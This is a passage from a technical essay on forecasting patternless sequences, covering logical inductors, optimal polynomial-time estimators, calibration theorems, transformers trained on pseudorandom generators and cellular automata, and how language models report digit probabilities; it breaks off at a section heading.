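A less cautious method of comparing forecasters can fail, as in the earlier example where a forecaster must predict each coin ten times as often as the previous one before learning how it landed. In their paper on unbounded delays, Garrabrant and colleagues also considered two gamblers, one always certain of heads and the other always certain of tails. They proved that no forecaster can keep its average loss close to that of whichever gambler is ahead.

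Suppose the forecaster's average probability of heads for the latest coin is at most 1/2, and the coin lands heads. The forecaster's average squared error on that coin is then at least 0.25. Since the latest coin accounts for more than nine tenths of all predictions, the forecaster's overall average error is at least 0.225, while the heads gambler's is at most 0.1. If the forecaster's average probability is above 1/2 and the coin lands tails, it falls behind the other gambler in the same way. To avoid this, its average probability would have to be on the correct side of 1/2 for every coin, but with fair coins it will be on the wrong side infinitely often.

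An obvious fix is to give later predictions less weight. Weighting the nth prediction by 1/(10n) gives each coin about the same influence, so the gamblers can no longer recover all their losses on one coin. But this weighting fails if the kth coin comes up 10^(10^k) times instead. Choosing a new weighting for each pattern of delays would amount to building in the right answer.

*Logical Induction* contains a version of this example without coins. The first sentence is the claim that digit Ack(1, 1) of pi is even, the next ten are the same claim about digit Ack(2, 2), the next hundred about digit Ack(3, 3), and so on. If nobody can predict the digits, the right probability is 1/2. But the share of true sentences does not converge, so the sequence is not pseudorandom in the sense of the first theorem.

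A second theorem covers such sequences by testing them only against weightings that wait. A deferral function f gives a day f(n) later than n, and a program must be able to compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n). A weighting is f-patient if there is a constant C such that

w_n + w_(n+1) + … + w_(f(n)) ≤ C for every n.

The second theorem also lets the right probability change from one sentence to the next. Let p_1, p_2, p_3 and so on be rational probabilities that are generable from the market, and let the sentences be decidable and easy to list, as before. Suppose that, for some deferral function f, every f-patient divergent weighting that is generable from the market satisfies

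(w_1(p_1 − t_1) + … + w_n(p_n − t_n)) / (w_1 + … + w_n) → 0.

Then P_n(φ_n) − p_n → 0. For the Benford sentences, p_n could be log10(2) rounded to n decimal places.

For the repeated digits of pi, f(n) = 10n is enough, because if day n falls in a block of identical sentences, day 10n falls after the block ends. A patient weighting therefore puts a total weight of at most C on each block, so no single block can dominate the average. If the parities of the digits are unpredictable, the weighted share of true sentences tends to 1/2, and so do the prices. The earlier proof works here if the trader counts a share bought on day n as open until at least day f(n), which limits its purchases between those days to one share in total.

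Prices near 1/2 are right for this sequence, but they look badly calibrated most of the time. At the end of the ninth block, more than 90% of the sentences so far have the same truth value. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor's average price on a selection of sentences approaches the share that are true if a fast program can work out each selected sentence's truth value before the next selected sentence comes up. For other selections, they proved only that the gap between the average price and the share of true sentences keeps returning to near zero.

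Long delays also slow learning. Garrabrant and colleagues derived a bound for EvOp, the algorithm that compares forecasters only on widely spaced questions. The bound applies the delay function repeatedly, and the number of repetitions is proportional to the logarithm of the permitted failure probability. If each answer takes ten times as long to arrive as its question did, 20 repetitions multiply the waiting time by 10^20. If delays grow like the Ackermann function, each repetition applies that function again.

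### The two questions from 2015

A logical inductor has both of the properties that Garrabrant and colleagues asked about in 2015, convergence along every chain of double negations and coherent limits:

- The price of each sentence converges. If it kept moving between, say, 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy one share whenever it was low, sell it whenever it was high, and gain 20 cents each time.
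- The limits are coherent. Suppose two sentences cannot both be true, but the price of "A or B" settles below the sum of the prices of A and B. A trader can buy a share of "A or B" and sell one of each of the others every day. The payments cancel whatever is true, and the trader keeps the difference.
- The prices also converge along the chain of double negations that starts from any sentence ψ. Each sentence in it is equivalent to ψ, so the gap between the price of the nth sentence on day n and that day's price of ψ tends to zero. If ψ is undecidable, the limit lies strictly between 0 and 1.

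But this does not exactly answer the two questions Garrabrant and colleagues asked, which concerned a different setting. The 2015 program A_{L,T} gives each sentence one probability, within a time limit set by the sentence's number. A logical inductor instead changes its prices every day, and the frequency theorems concern the price of the nth sentence on day n. The price of each Benford sentence later moves to 0 or 1.

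The time limits are also hard to reconcile. An irreducible pattern looks random to programs with T(N) steps, and recognising its members can take that long too. Traders that could recognise every such pattern would therefore need about T(N) steps, and the inductor that handled them would need more. The definition of an irreducible pattern covers only rules that finish within T(N) steps, so the inductor's prices might contain information that the definition does not rule out.

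### No rate of convergence and no practical algorithm

The frequency theorems don't give any day by which a price will be close to p. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, for a theory that can describe computer programs, no computable bound on the waiting time can work for all provable sentences. Suppose a program could compute, for each sentence φ and each margin ε, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is provable. We could then decide whether any given φ is provable by running two searches side by side:

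- Search for a proof of φ.
- Search for a margin ε and a day after the computed one on which the price is 1 − ε or less.

If φ is provable, the first search succeeds and the second cannot. If φ is not provable, its price has a limit below 1, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide provability in such a theory, so none can compute the bound. Some particular pseudorandom sequence might still have a computable bound, but the paper doesn't give one.

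Like the Benford test, the criterion concerns only the long run. If someone replaced every price on day 23 with zero, the market would still be a logical inductor.

Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time of their algorithm "abysmal" and do not intend it for practical use. They compare it with Solomonoff's uncomputable method of prediction, which has influenced practical methods that combine many forecasters. In their shorter 2017 paper, they add that it is hard to see how their algorithm revises its probabilities, and that a more principled account might be possible.

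### Estimators judged on random questions

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) starts with a simpler bet. A car passes with the number plate 7614829, and a friend offers you odds of 10 to 1 against the number being prime. You can quickly see that it is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The density of primes near it is about 1/ln 7,614,829, or 6.3%. Ruling out those three factors multiplies this by 2, 3/2 and 5/4, which gives about 24%. (Kosoy rounds more roughly and gets 22%.) The bet is worth taking at those odds, although you would lose it because the number is 271 × 28,099.

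This bet has a known deadline, since testing the number directly takes a predictable amount of time. A bet that there are no odd perfect numbers might never be settled, and the axioms of set theory neither prove nor disprove the continuum hypothesis. Kosoy doubted that probabilities for such sentences are as meaningful, and instead studied forecasts for questions drawn at random from a given distribution.

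For each size k, let D_k be a probability distribution over questions, and let f(x) be 1 if the answer to question x is yes and 0 if it is no. An estimator P is a program that returns a forecast P(x) in time polynomial in k. It is an optimal polynomial-time estimator if, for every other such program Q, there is a negligible function ε(k) with

E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε(k),

where E is the average over questions drawn from D_k and any coin tosses by the programs. Kosoy also studied versions that allow larger errors, or give the programs a short string of advice for each k.

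### When a constant is the best forecast

A counterpart of an irreducible pattern is easy to define for random questions. Let W(x) be 1 if a polynomial-time selection rule accepts x and 0 if it rejects it. The rule may toss coins. We can call a problem irreducible with expectation p if, for every such rule,

|E[W(x)(f(x) − p)]|

is negligible. This quantity is the probability that the rule accepts a question, times the distance between p and the share of yes answers among the accepted questions. A rule can therefore find a group with a clearly different share only if the group is extremely rare.

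A problem is irreducible with expectation p exactly when the constant forecast p is an optimal polynomial-time estimator. If we assume for simplicity that p is rational, both directions follow from expanding a square.

First suppose that the problem is irreducible, and let Q be any other estimator. We can assume that its forecasts lie between 0 and 1, since moving them into that range only improves its score. Then

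E[(Q − f)²] = E[(p − f)²] + E[(Q − p)²] + 2E[(Q − p)(p − f)].

The last term is negligible. Consider one rule that accepts x with probability max(Q(x) − p, 0) and another that accepts x with probability max(p − Q(x), 0). Irreducibility makes a quantity negligible for each rule, and the last term is a combination of these two quantities. The middle term is never negative, so Q cannot beat the constant p by more than a negligible amount.

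Now suppose that the problem is not irreducible. Then there is a rule W and a power d such that |E[W(f − p)]| is at least 1/k^d for infinitely many k, and the sign is the same for infinitely many of these. If the sign is positive, forecast p + 1/k^d when W accepts the question and p when it doesn't. For those k, this changes the average squared error by at most

1/k^(2d) − 2/k^(2d) = −1/k^(2d).

This improvement is not negligible, so the constant p is not optimal. If the sign is negative, the better forecast on the accepted questions is p − 1/k^d instead.

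Kosoy proved a more general relation, which also covers non-constant estimators, between having the lowest squared error and having errors that no fast program can detect. In one direction, the permitted error grows to its square root, just as 1/k^(2d) corresponds to 1/k^d here.

The first expansion also gives a kind of Benford test. If Q is optimal too, its score can exceed that of the constant p only negligibly, so E[(Q − p)²] is negligible and every optimal estimator for the problem is close to p on average. Kosoy proved that any two optimal estimators for the same problem are close in this sense, much as Dawid had shown for calibrated forecasters.

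### A hard-core bit

The theorem gives a second proof that the constant 1/2 is an optimal estimator for the hard-core bit of a random input. If a fast rule could pick out questions whose answer is 1 clearly more than half the time, we could guess 1 on those questions and toss a coin on the rest, and we would be right with probability 1/2 + E[W(f − 1/2)]. Because the bit is hard-core, this advantage over chance must be negligible. The same argument covers groups with too many 0s, so the problem is irreducible with expectation 1/2.

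Kosoy proved that optimal estimators combine much like ordinary probabilities, adding for mutually exclusive events and multiplying for suitably independent ones. The ten-bit approximation to the Benford frequency therefore also works with hard-core bits from ten independently drawn inputs. Each of the 1,024 possible strings has an optimal forecast of 1/1,024, so the optimal forecast that the string, read as a binary number, is below 308 is 308/1,024.

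A program can also learn these values from solved examples, which are easy to generate by drawing an input and computing both the question and its answer. For problems of this type, Kosoy constructed an estimator that generates many solved examples, tries every program up to a slowly growing length on them, and uses the one with the lowest squared error. The estimator satisfies a looser standard than "negligible", but it does not need to be given the right frequency. This method would not work for digits of pi at Ackermann-sized positions, because nobody can produce enough solved examples.

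### The same digits under both approaches

Kosoy's definition does not work for the digits of pi if there is only one question of each size. Suppose the question of size k is whether digit number Ack(k, k) is a 7. An optimal estimator must do almost as well as both a program that always answers 0 and one that always answers 1. For every k, one of these two has an error of zero, so the optimal estimator's error must be negligible too. Its answers would have to be nearly correct, so the constant 1/10 is not optimal.

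Drawing n at random from the k-bit numbers avoids this problem. The table compares what each approach then requires and guarantees for the sentences "digit number Ack(n, n) of pi is a 7".

| | Logical inductor | Optimal polynomial-time estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Price of sentence n on day n | Estimate for sentence n, with n a random k-bit number |
| Time for finding patterns | Polynomial in n, with access to the prices | Polynomial in k, the length of n |
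| Assumption | The share of 7s tends to 1/10 under every weighting generable from the market | For every fast rule, the probability of acceptance times the deviation from 1/10 is negligible |
| Guarantee | The price tends to 1/10 | The average squared distance from 1/10 is negligible |
| Possible exceptions | For any margin of error, finitely many n | A negligible share of the k-bit numbers for each k |

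Neither assumption implies the other. Suppose the digit were a 7 whenever n is a power of two. Only one k-bit number is a power of two, so the constant 1/10 would remain an optimal estimator. But a trader could easily list these sentences, and a logical inductor's prices for them would tend to $1. Now suppose 7s appeared with probability 1/10 + 1/k among the k-bit numbers, with no other pattern. The inductor's prices would still tend to 1/10, because the excess tends to zero. But 1/k is not negligible, so an estimator that answered 1/10 + 1/k would beat the constant.

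The two approaches assign different probabilities to hard-core bits if we list the questions from shortest to longest. Traders then have time to try every input, so the inductor's prices approach 0 or 1, while the constant 1/2 remains optimal among Kosoy's estimators.

We could keep the answers from the traders by listing only one question of each length, perhaps taking its strings from the binary digits of pi. If the resulting bits were pseudorandom with frequency 1/2, the inductor's prices would tend to 1/2. We would have to assume this pseudorandomness separately, because the hardness of a one-way function concerns random inputs and guarantees nothing about a fixed sequence of them.

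## Neural networks trained on pseudorandom sequences

BenfordLearner and the logical inductor learn the frequency of a patternless sequence, but both are far too slow to use. Neural networks are fast enough. A neural network is a program with many adjustable values, called parameters, and training changes these in small steps to lower the average penalty on a set of examples. The penalty is usually log loss, which is log2(1/q) bits when the network gives probability q to the correct answer. This is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 0 bits for a probability of 1. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, so a network trained on a patternless sequence should learn to forecast its frequency.

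### The entropy floor and overfitting

Suppose a share p of the answers are "true" and nothing else helps to predict them. A forecaster who always answers q pays an average of

p log2(1/q) + (1 − p) log2(1/(1 − q)) bits per question.

The expected log loss is lowest at q = p. This minimum is called the entropy floor because no forecaster can average less in the long run on such a sequence. For p = 0.301, it is 0.8825 bits.

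| Forecasts on new questions | Average log loss in bits | Above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.301 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Always 1/2 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Always 1/9 | 1.07 | 0.19 |
| Always 0.01 | 2.01 | 1.13 |
| 0.99 for a random 30.1% of questions, 0.01 for the rest | 2.80 | 1.92 |

A network can get below the floor on its training questions by memorising the answers. If it gives each correct answer a probability of 0.99, its loss is 0.0145 bits per question. Memorising doesn't help with new questions, and a network that stayed equally confident on them would have the loss in the last row of the table. Overfitting is the gap between the average loss on new questions and on training questions, which is about 2.8 bits here. A network that always forecasts 0.301 has no such gap, apart from chance differences.

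A loss below the floor on enough new questions is evidence of a pattern. A predictor that always answers 0.301 has a loss of 1.73 bits on each true sentence and 0.52 on each false one, so its average loss over 10,000 questions has a standard deviation of about 0.006 bits. An average of 0.86 bits would be four standard deviations below the floor.

Researchers have trained neural networks on sequences whose terms they can compute, rather than on the Benford sentences, because only the first two of those have known answers.

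### When a low loss makes forecasts calibrated

Training rarely reaches the lowest possible loss. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, asked how close to that minimum a network must come for its forecasts to be calibrated. They considered relabelling, which changes all forecasts of a given value to the same new value. If only 30% of the sentences with a forecast of 0.5 are true, for example, changing those forecasts to 0.3 lowers the expected loss. A forecaster is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling lowers its expected loss.

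A network can't easily carry out relabellings that jump about, so Błasiok and colleagues allowed only gradual ones. The correction η(f) added to a forecast f may not change faster than f itself. For squared error, let G be the most that a gradual relabelling can save. Let S be the largest possible average of (y − f)η(f), where y is 1 for a true sentence and 0 for a false one, and η is gradual and stays between −1 and 1. S is a measure of miscalibration, and

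S² ≤ G ≤ 2S.

The correction η(f) reduces the loss by 2(y − f)η(f) − η(f)², and both bounds follow from this. The first term averages at most 2S, which gives the upper bound. Multiplying the best η by S gives the lower bound, because the average reduction is then at least 2S² − S² = S².

Replacing every forecast f with p is a gradual relabelling. On a patternless sequence, it lowers the average squared error by the average of (f − p)², provided that the share of true sentences is p in every subset picked out by the network's forecasts. If no gradual relabelling can lower the error by more than 0.0001, the forecasts are typically within 0.01 of p.

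Simple models can fail this condition even after perfect training. In one example from the paper, x is uniformly distributed between −3 and 1 for false cases and between −1 and 3 for true ones, and both kinds are equally common. Half of the cases in the overlap, between −1 and 1, are therefore true. Logistic regression fits a single S-shaped curve, so its forecasts rise across the overlap, although a constant forecast of 1/2 there would be perfectly calibrated. A deep network could correct such an error with a few extra layers, so Błasiok and colleagues think a well-trained one will usually have removed it already.

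The condition concerns the loss on new questions. Earlier image classifiers fitted small training sets almost exactly and were poorly calibrated. Many large language models train on each example only once, so their training loss is close to their loss on new text. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends the link between loss and calibration to forecasts with many possible answers, such as the ten digits.

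### Outcome indistinguishability and multicalibration

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, proposed a stricter standard than overall calibration, modelled on cryptographic pseudorandomness. Suppose a program forecasts each patient's probability of surviving for five years. A tester receives a patient's file with either the real outcome or one drawn at random using the forecast probability, and accepts or rejects it. The forecasts are outcome indistinguishable for a class of testers if, for every tester in the class, the probability of accepting differs by at most a small ε between real and simulated outcomes.

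The real outcomes may already be fixed, as in the earlier example of rainy days chosen before the start of time. If half of the patients are certain to survive, but no efficient tester can identify which half, a forecast of 1/2 for every patient meets the standard.

Dwork and colleagues distinguished four versions, in which the testers see only the outcome, also the forecast for that patient, forecasts for any patient they ask about, or the program's code. For testers that see the patient's own forecast and are circuits of size s, a forecaster of size proportional to s/ε² always exists, however complicated the process behind the outcomes. They also proved that this version is equivalent to multicalibration. Forecasts f(x) are multicalibrated with error γ if

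|E[c(x, f(x)) × (y − f(x))]| ≤ γ

for every auditor c in some class, where an auditor is a function with values between −1 and 1. An auditor with values 0 and 1 is like a selection rule that can also see the forecast. If it selects a tenth of all questions and γ is 0.01, the average forecast on those questions is within 0.1 of the share that are true. If it selects only 1% of them, the condition guarantees nothing.

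In Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, the auditors are networks with k nodes, the simple units that make up a network. For any α > 0, the networks with n nodes and the lowest possible squared error for their size are multicalibrated with error √α, except at no more than (k + 2)/α values of n. The proof has three steps:

1. If an auditor finds an error greater than √α, adding a suitable multiple of c to the forecasts lowers the squared error by more than α. The corrected forecaster is itself a network, with k + 2 more nodes.
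2. The lowest achievable error never rises with n and always lies between 0 and 1. Along the sizes n, n + (k + 2), n + 2(k + 2) and so on, it can therefore drop by more than α at most 1/α times. There are k + 2 such series of sizes, which gives the limit of (k + 2)/α.
3. At every other size, k + 2 more nodes can't lower the error by more than α, so no auditor finds an error greater than √α.

With k = 1,000 and α = 0.0001, the theorem allows about ten million exceptional sizes, which is 1% of the sizes up to a billion nodes.

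In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Cao and Vempala (2025) proved a similar theorem for recurrent networks, which process text one token (a word, part of a word or another symbol) at a time. If a tester that looks at k tokens can tell the network's text from the training text with advantage α, some larger network has a loss at least α²/(4k) lower per token, measured with natural logarithms. Their method therefore tries slightly larger networks until the loss hardly falls. The network size needed is polynomial in k, but their bound on its running time grows exponentially with k. They also note that, if factoring is hard, no such network can reliably complete sentences like "The prime factors of 49990139543 are ..." once the numbers are large enough.

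Both theorems concern networks with the lowest loss for their size. Neither shows that gradient descent, the usual training method, finds such a network.

### From memorising to finding the rule

Much of the experimental work uses transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer reads a sequence and gives probabilities for the next token. Its layers contain attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions. Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers on linear congruential generators, which compute each number from the last:

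x_(t+1) = (a × x_t + c) mod m.

With m = 16, a = 5 and c = 3, starting from 0, the sequence is

0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9,

and then it repeats. Every number from 0 to 15 appears once, in an order that looks shuffled. But even and odd numbers alternate, and the remainders on division by 4 run 0, 3, 2, 1 over and over. In general, if m is a power of two and the sequence takes all m values before repeating, the lowest binary digit repeats every 2 terms, the next every 4, the next every 8 and so on.

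The training set contained 100,000 sequences with many values of a and c, and the test sequences used other values. For m = 2,048, a transformer with one layer and one attention head was enough. To predict a number, it copied the lowest k binary digits of the number 2^k places earlier, where 2^k was the largest power of two available. Its accuracy jumped at positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, as more digits became predictable. Two-layer networks that took numbers split into 8-bit pieces reached 100% accuracy for m = 2^32. The number of terms they needed to reach it grew roughly as the fourth root of m.

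The network learned the rule late in training. In a harder version, where m also varied and the test used new values of it, the network first learned to predict sequences that had already started to repeat, by copying earlier terms. Much later it suddenly began to predict sequences that had not yet repeated, and its accuracy on new values of m rose at the same time. The network needed at least three layers to do this. Separate attention heads handled remainders for different primes, and when the researchers disabled the head for 7, the network could no longer predict the base-7 digits.

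In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) then trained transformers on permuted congruential generators, which scramble each number's bits and hide part of the number before output. The numerical library NumPy uses one by default. The transformers had four layers and up to 52 million parameters, and the largest dataset contained about 5.4 billion tokens. For m = 2^16, a network trained on a single type of generator almost always predicted the next output correctly after 128 outputs, even for values of a and c not used in training. A network trained on several types together was correct more than 90% of the time after 512 outputs.

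When the training set was small, the networks partly memorised it. As Tao and Barkeshli added more combinations of a and c, accuracy fell at the 64th position of the training sequences and rose at the 128th position of new sequences. About a million of the more than 500 million possible combinations were enough for the networks to generalise to new sequences.

In another experiment, the network saw only the highest bit of each number from a linear generator with m = 2^16. It still predicted the 256th bit correctly 95% of the time. A calibrated forecaster with that accuracy could have a log loss of 0.29 bits, compared with a minimum expected loss of 1 bit for fair coin tosses.

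### Why looking random is not enough

A person shown that series of single bits would probably take it for coin tosses. Standard statistical tests can also fail to distinguish a generator's output from random bits. Tao and Barkeshli note that a linear generator passes BigCrush, a demanding collection of such tests, if its state has 88 bits, and that permuted generators need no more than 49. The networks were trained on smaller generators, with at most 32 bits. But the larger generators follow equally short rules, and none of them produces an irreducible pattern.

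For a fixed generator and starting value, a selection rule can accept only true sentences of the form "the top bit of the nth output is a 1". The rule can contain a, c, m and the starting value, which take only a few hundred bits to write down. It can then compute the nth state by repeatedly combining the update rule with itself, using a number of multiplications proportional to log n. A rule can also accept only true sentences about the digits of Champernowne's constant.

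The network has a harder task because it must infer a and c from the outputs it sees. In the experiments, it needed about √m/2 outputs to reach 90% accuracy on a permuted generator, which is 1,024 outputs for m = 2^22. If the same relation held for NumPy's default generator, where m = 2^128, a network would need about nine quintillion outputs. Yet an attack published in 2020 recovers that generator's state from 64 outputs, given the multiplier, in up to 20,000 hours of processor time. A network's failure at full size would therefore be weak evidence about whether the generator is predictable.

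Networks can also fail on generators that other networks of the same design can predict. At m = 2^20, a transformer that started from random parameters was still at 4% accuracy after 75,000 training steps. Transformers that started from the parameters of a network trained on m = 2^18 learned the sequence within the same number of steps. Someone who had tried only random starting parameters might have concluded that the sequence had little pattern.

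*Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) proves that a transformer with suitable parameters can run a linear congruential generator or the Mersenne Twister, another widely used generator. The problem is therefore not simply that a transformer can't represent the rule. However, the proof constructs these parameters by hand, and training may not find them.

### Networks that settle at a frequency

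Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, proposed a way to separate what a time-limited observer can learn from data from what looks random to it. Among all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T, take the program P that minimises

length of P in bits + expected log loss of P on the data.

The length of P is the data's epiplexity, a measure of learnable structure. P's expected log loss is the data's time-bounded entropy. For a long patternless sequence with p = 0.301, we expect the best program to be short and always forecast about 0.301. The epiplexity would then be small, and the entropy would be about 0.8825 bits per question.

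Finzi and colleagues proved a theorem about cryptographic generators that stretch k random bits into n bits. If no polynomial-time test can distinguish the output from random bits with an advantage above ε, then the output's time-bounded entropy is more than n − 2 − nε bits and its epiplexity is at most a constant plus nε. A generator that stretches 256 bits to a million therefore produces outputs with about a million bits of time-bounded entropy, although the seed determines them completely. The theorem applies to the best possible time-limited program, so a trained network can't do better unless it breaks the generator.

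Their experiments used elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each contain a 0 or a 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. Transformers with up to nine layers saw a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The results depended on the rule:

- Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's value. After 48 steps this has merely shifted the row, and the networks quickly learned to predict it.
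- Under rule 54, rows contain moving shapes that collide in regular ways. The loss fell slowly and continued to fall with more computation.
- Rule 30 produces rows that look random, and the networks made no progress on them.

The networks trained on rule 30 had all the information they needed, so their uncertainty was purely logical. An ordinary program can compute the answer with 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates, which takes a tiny fraction of a second. The sequence was therefore patternless for these networks but not for other fast programs, which no one could have learned from the loss curve alone.

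Working out intermediate steps can remove this kind of uncertainty. In another experiment with rule 54, some networks had to write out every fourth row up to the 64th. With little computation, they did worse than networks that predicted the 64th row directly. Above a certain amount of computation, they suddenly did better, probably because they had learned to apply the rule itself.

A network can also learn highly uneven frequencies. The Lorenz equations describe a chaotic system in which small differences grow by a factor of about e in each Lyapunov time. Finzi and colleagues gave a language model the starting state to 10 bits per coordinate and trained it to predict the state 30 Lyapunov times later. Ten bits of precision are enough to predict the state for only about seven Lyapunov times. The model's loss was nearly the same as that of a model not given the starting state, but points sampled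 from its forecasts reproduced the butterfly-shaped region where the system spends its time, with roughly the right density.

This resembles the behavior needed to pass the Benford test, since the network gave the long-run frequencies when it could not predict the particular case. However, the uncertainty was only partly logical, because rounding the starting state to 10 bits discarded information that no amount of computation could recover.

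The researchers also used Rule 30 to test whether training can reach an exact entropy floor. They hid h of the 32 cells in the starting row, for h up to 5, and asked for the row four steps later. Because the hidden cells can be filled in 2^h ways, the lowest possible average loss is h bits per row, and three-layer networks reached it. The computation they needed grew exponentially with h, as it would if they were checking every filling.

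### Networks that use a partial pattern

A number is squarefree if no square larger than 1 divides it, so 10 is squarefree and 12 is not. In *Studying number theory with deep learning*, Lowry-Duda (2025) trained transformers to recognise squarefree numbers and to compute the Möbius function μ(n), which is 0 if n is not squarefree. If n is squarefree, μ(n) is +1 when n has an even number of prime factors and −1 when it has an odd number, so it agrees with the Liouville function on these numbers.

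The networks had four layers and about 10 million parameters. They were trained on 1.8 million random numbers up to 10^13 and tested on another 200,000. To hide divisibility by squares, Lowry-Duda represented each number only by its remainders when divided by the first 100 primes. These remainders determine the number, but reconstructing it takes some computation.

About 60.8% of whole numbers are squarefree, so always answering "yes" is right 60.8% of the time. The networks were right 70.64% of the time. A network that saw only the remainders for 2 and 3 did almost as well, at 70.1%, and this led Lowry-Duda to the explanation. Numbers that aren't squarefree are often multiples of 4, so they are more often even:

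| | Share that are squarefree | Best guess | Share of correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd numbers | 81.1% | Squarefree | 81.1% |
| Even numbers | 40.5% | Not squarefree | 59.5% |
| All numbers, using parity | 60.8% | As above | 70.3% |

Using divisibility by the first 25 primes raises the accuracy only to 70.34%. Always forecasting 0.608 gives a log loss of 0.966 bits per number, while forecasting 0.811 for odd numbers and 0.405 for even numbers gives 0.837. The constant forecast is calibrated overall, but the auditor that selects the even numbers detects its error immediately.

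The networks computed the Möbius function μ(n) correctly 51% of the time, compared with 39% for always answering 0. All of this gain came from recognising numbers that aren't squarefree. They did no better than chance at distinguishing +1 from −1. *On (not) learning the Möbius function* (2026) proves lower bounds on learning by noisy gradient descent, a simplified model of ordinary training. The bounds suggest that a network may be able to detect squarefree numbers but not the parity of the number of prime factors.

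As with the Liouville function, a primality test gives an advantage that these networks missed. Primes make up about 3.5% of the numbers up to 10^13 and 5.7% of the squarefree ones, and μ is −1 at every prime. A predictor that answers −1 for primes and +1 for other squarefree numbers is right about 55.7% of the time. Lowry-Duda ended with a challenge to beat 51% using quickly computable inputs. This rule does so in the range of the experiment, though its advantage shrinks to zero as the numbers grow.

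The networks also failed at tasks that could be solved from their inputs. Given a number's remainders for all 100 primes, they could not learn to predict its remainder on division by 4 or whether it was below 5 × 10^12. Lowry-Duda therefore calls a small transformer a "one-sided oracle". Its success shows that the inputs contain useful information, but its failure may be due to the network's size or training method.

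### Powers of 3 and digits of pi

Tao and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, from 2021, in which Amigo and co-workers trained a fully connected network, a simpler design than a transformer, to predict a sequence. Each term in the sequence is the previous one plus π, with the whole part discarded. The fractional parts of the base-10 logarithms of 3, 9, 27 and so on follow the same rule with log10(3) in place of π, and they determine the leading digits of these ordinary powers of 3.

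The task would be harder for a network that saw only the leading digits, but it could still predict well by using each digit to narrow down the fractional part. After a thousand digits, the next one would be in doubt only about one time in a thousand. A network that had found this strategy would have a log loss of almost zero, compared with 2.88 bits per digit for one that had learned only Benford's law.

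A network that found no pattern in the digits of pi would settle at a loss of log2(10), or about 3.32 bits per digit. This would not show that the digits are irreducible, since a program can compute them within N² steps.

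## Digit frequencies in what language models write and estimate

A network trained only on digits of pi has one set of digit frequencies to learn. A language model learns from text full of prices, dates and page numbers, which have different digit frequencies, and its developers then train it further to answer questions. When such a model can't work out a digit, the probability we get from it depends on how we ask.

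### Three probabilities for the same digit

Nobody knows the first digit of 3↑↑↑3. There are three ways to get a language model's probability that it is a 1:

- Ask for the probability and read the number in the reply.
- Ask for the digit and look up the probability that the model gives to "1" as its next token.
- Ask for a digit many times and count how often the reply is 1.

If the model answers at once, the frequency of each digit should match its next-token probability, apart from chance variation. The two can differ if the model reasons first, because the reasoning may already determine the digit. They can also differ if the model writes many digits in one reply, because it can see the earlier ones.

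The probability a model states for a first digit can differ from both its next-token probability for that digit and how often it writes the digit, even when the model makes no mistake. A model that applies Benford's law should state a 30.1% probability that the first digit is 1. If it has to guess the digit, always answering 1 is best, because that is right 30.1% of the time, while drawing digits with Benford's frequencies is right only 16.5% of the time. Training that rewards correct answers therefore pushes the next-token probability of "1" towards 100%. The same model may well write 7 when asked for a random digit.

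In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) use a biased coin to argue that next-token probabilities can't match three different targets at once: the most likely wording of a text about coin tosses, the best prediction of a toss, and the probability of heads. They recommend asking the model to state the probability. *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* reports next-token probabilities for questions whose wording determines the probability of each option. GPT-5.2 put almost all its probability on the more likely option, and GPT-4.1-mini on whichever option came first.

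Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, told models a coin's probability of heads and asked them to simulate the coin. The models' next-token probabilities were far off, but their stated probabilities and sequences of 30 tosses came much closer. Models also estimated how members of various groups answer opinion questions. Their error is the share of probability that would have to move to other answers to match the real responses. GPT-4's error was 0.229 for stated distributions, 0.278 for sequences of 30 answers and 0.550 for next-token probabilities. The next-token error was larger than the 0.363 from splitting the probability evenly between the answers.

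More recent work finds the same disagreement. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared stated and next-token distributions for questions from the World Values Survey. The most likely answer differed between the two distributions on 37% of the questions, averaged over three open models. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models described a population's behaviour more accurately than they simulated it. Models trained specifically on behavioural data tended to do the reverse, and one of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second at simulating and last at describing.

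Token probabilities are sometimes more reliable than stated ones. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review by Steyvers and Peters that found this for models' confidence in their own answers, where stated confidence was more often too high. A question about an uncomputed digit has one fixed answer, like a factual question, but the best probability to assign without computing the digit is a frequency, as in a survey. We therefore can't tell from these results which measure would do better on digits.

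Some models store several digits in one token, which also complicates the use of next-token probabilities. To find the probability that a number starts with 1, we then have to add up the probabilities of "1", "12", "137" and every other token that begins with a 1. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) trained small networks to extract a model's forecast of the next value in a time series from its internal state, without the model writing out any numbers. The networks identified the forecast's order of magnitude more than 90% of the time.

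### Too many small digits in arithmetic

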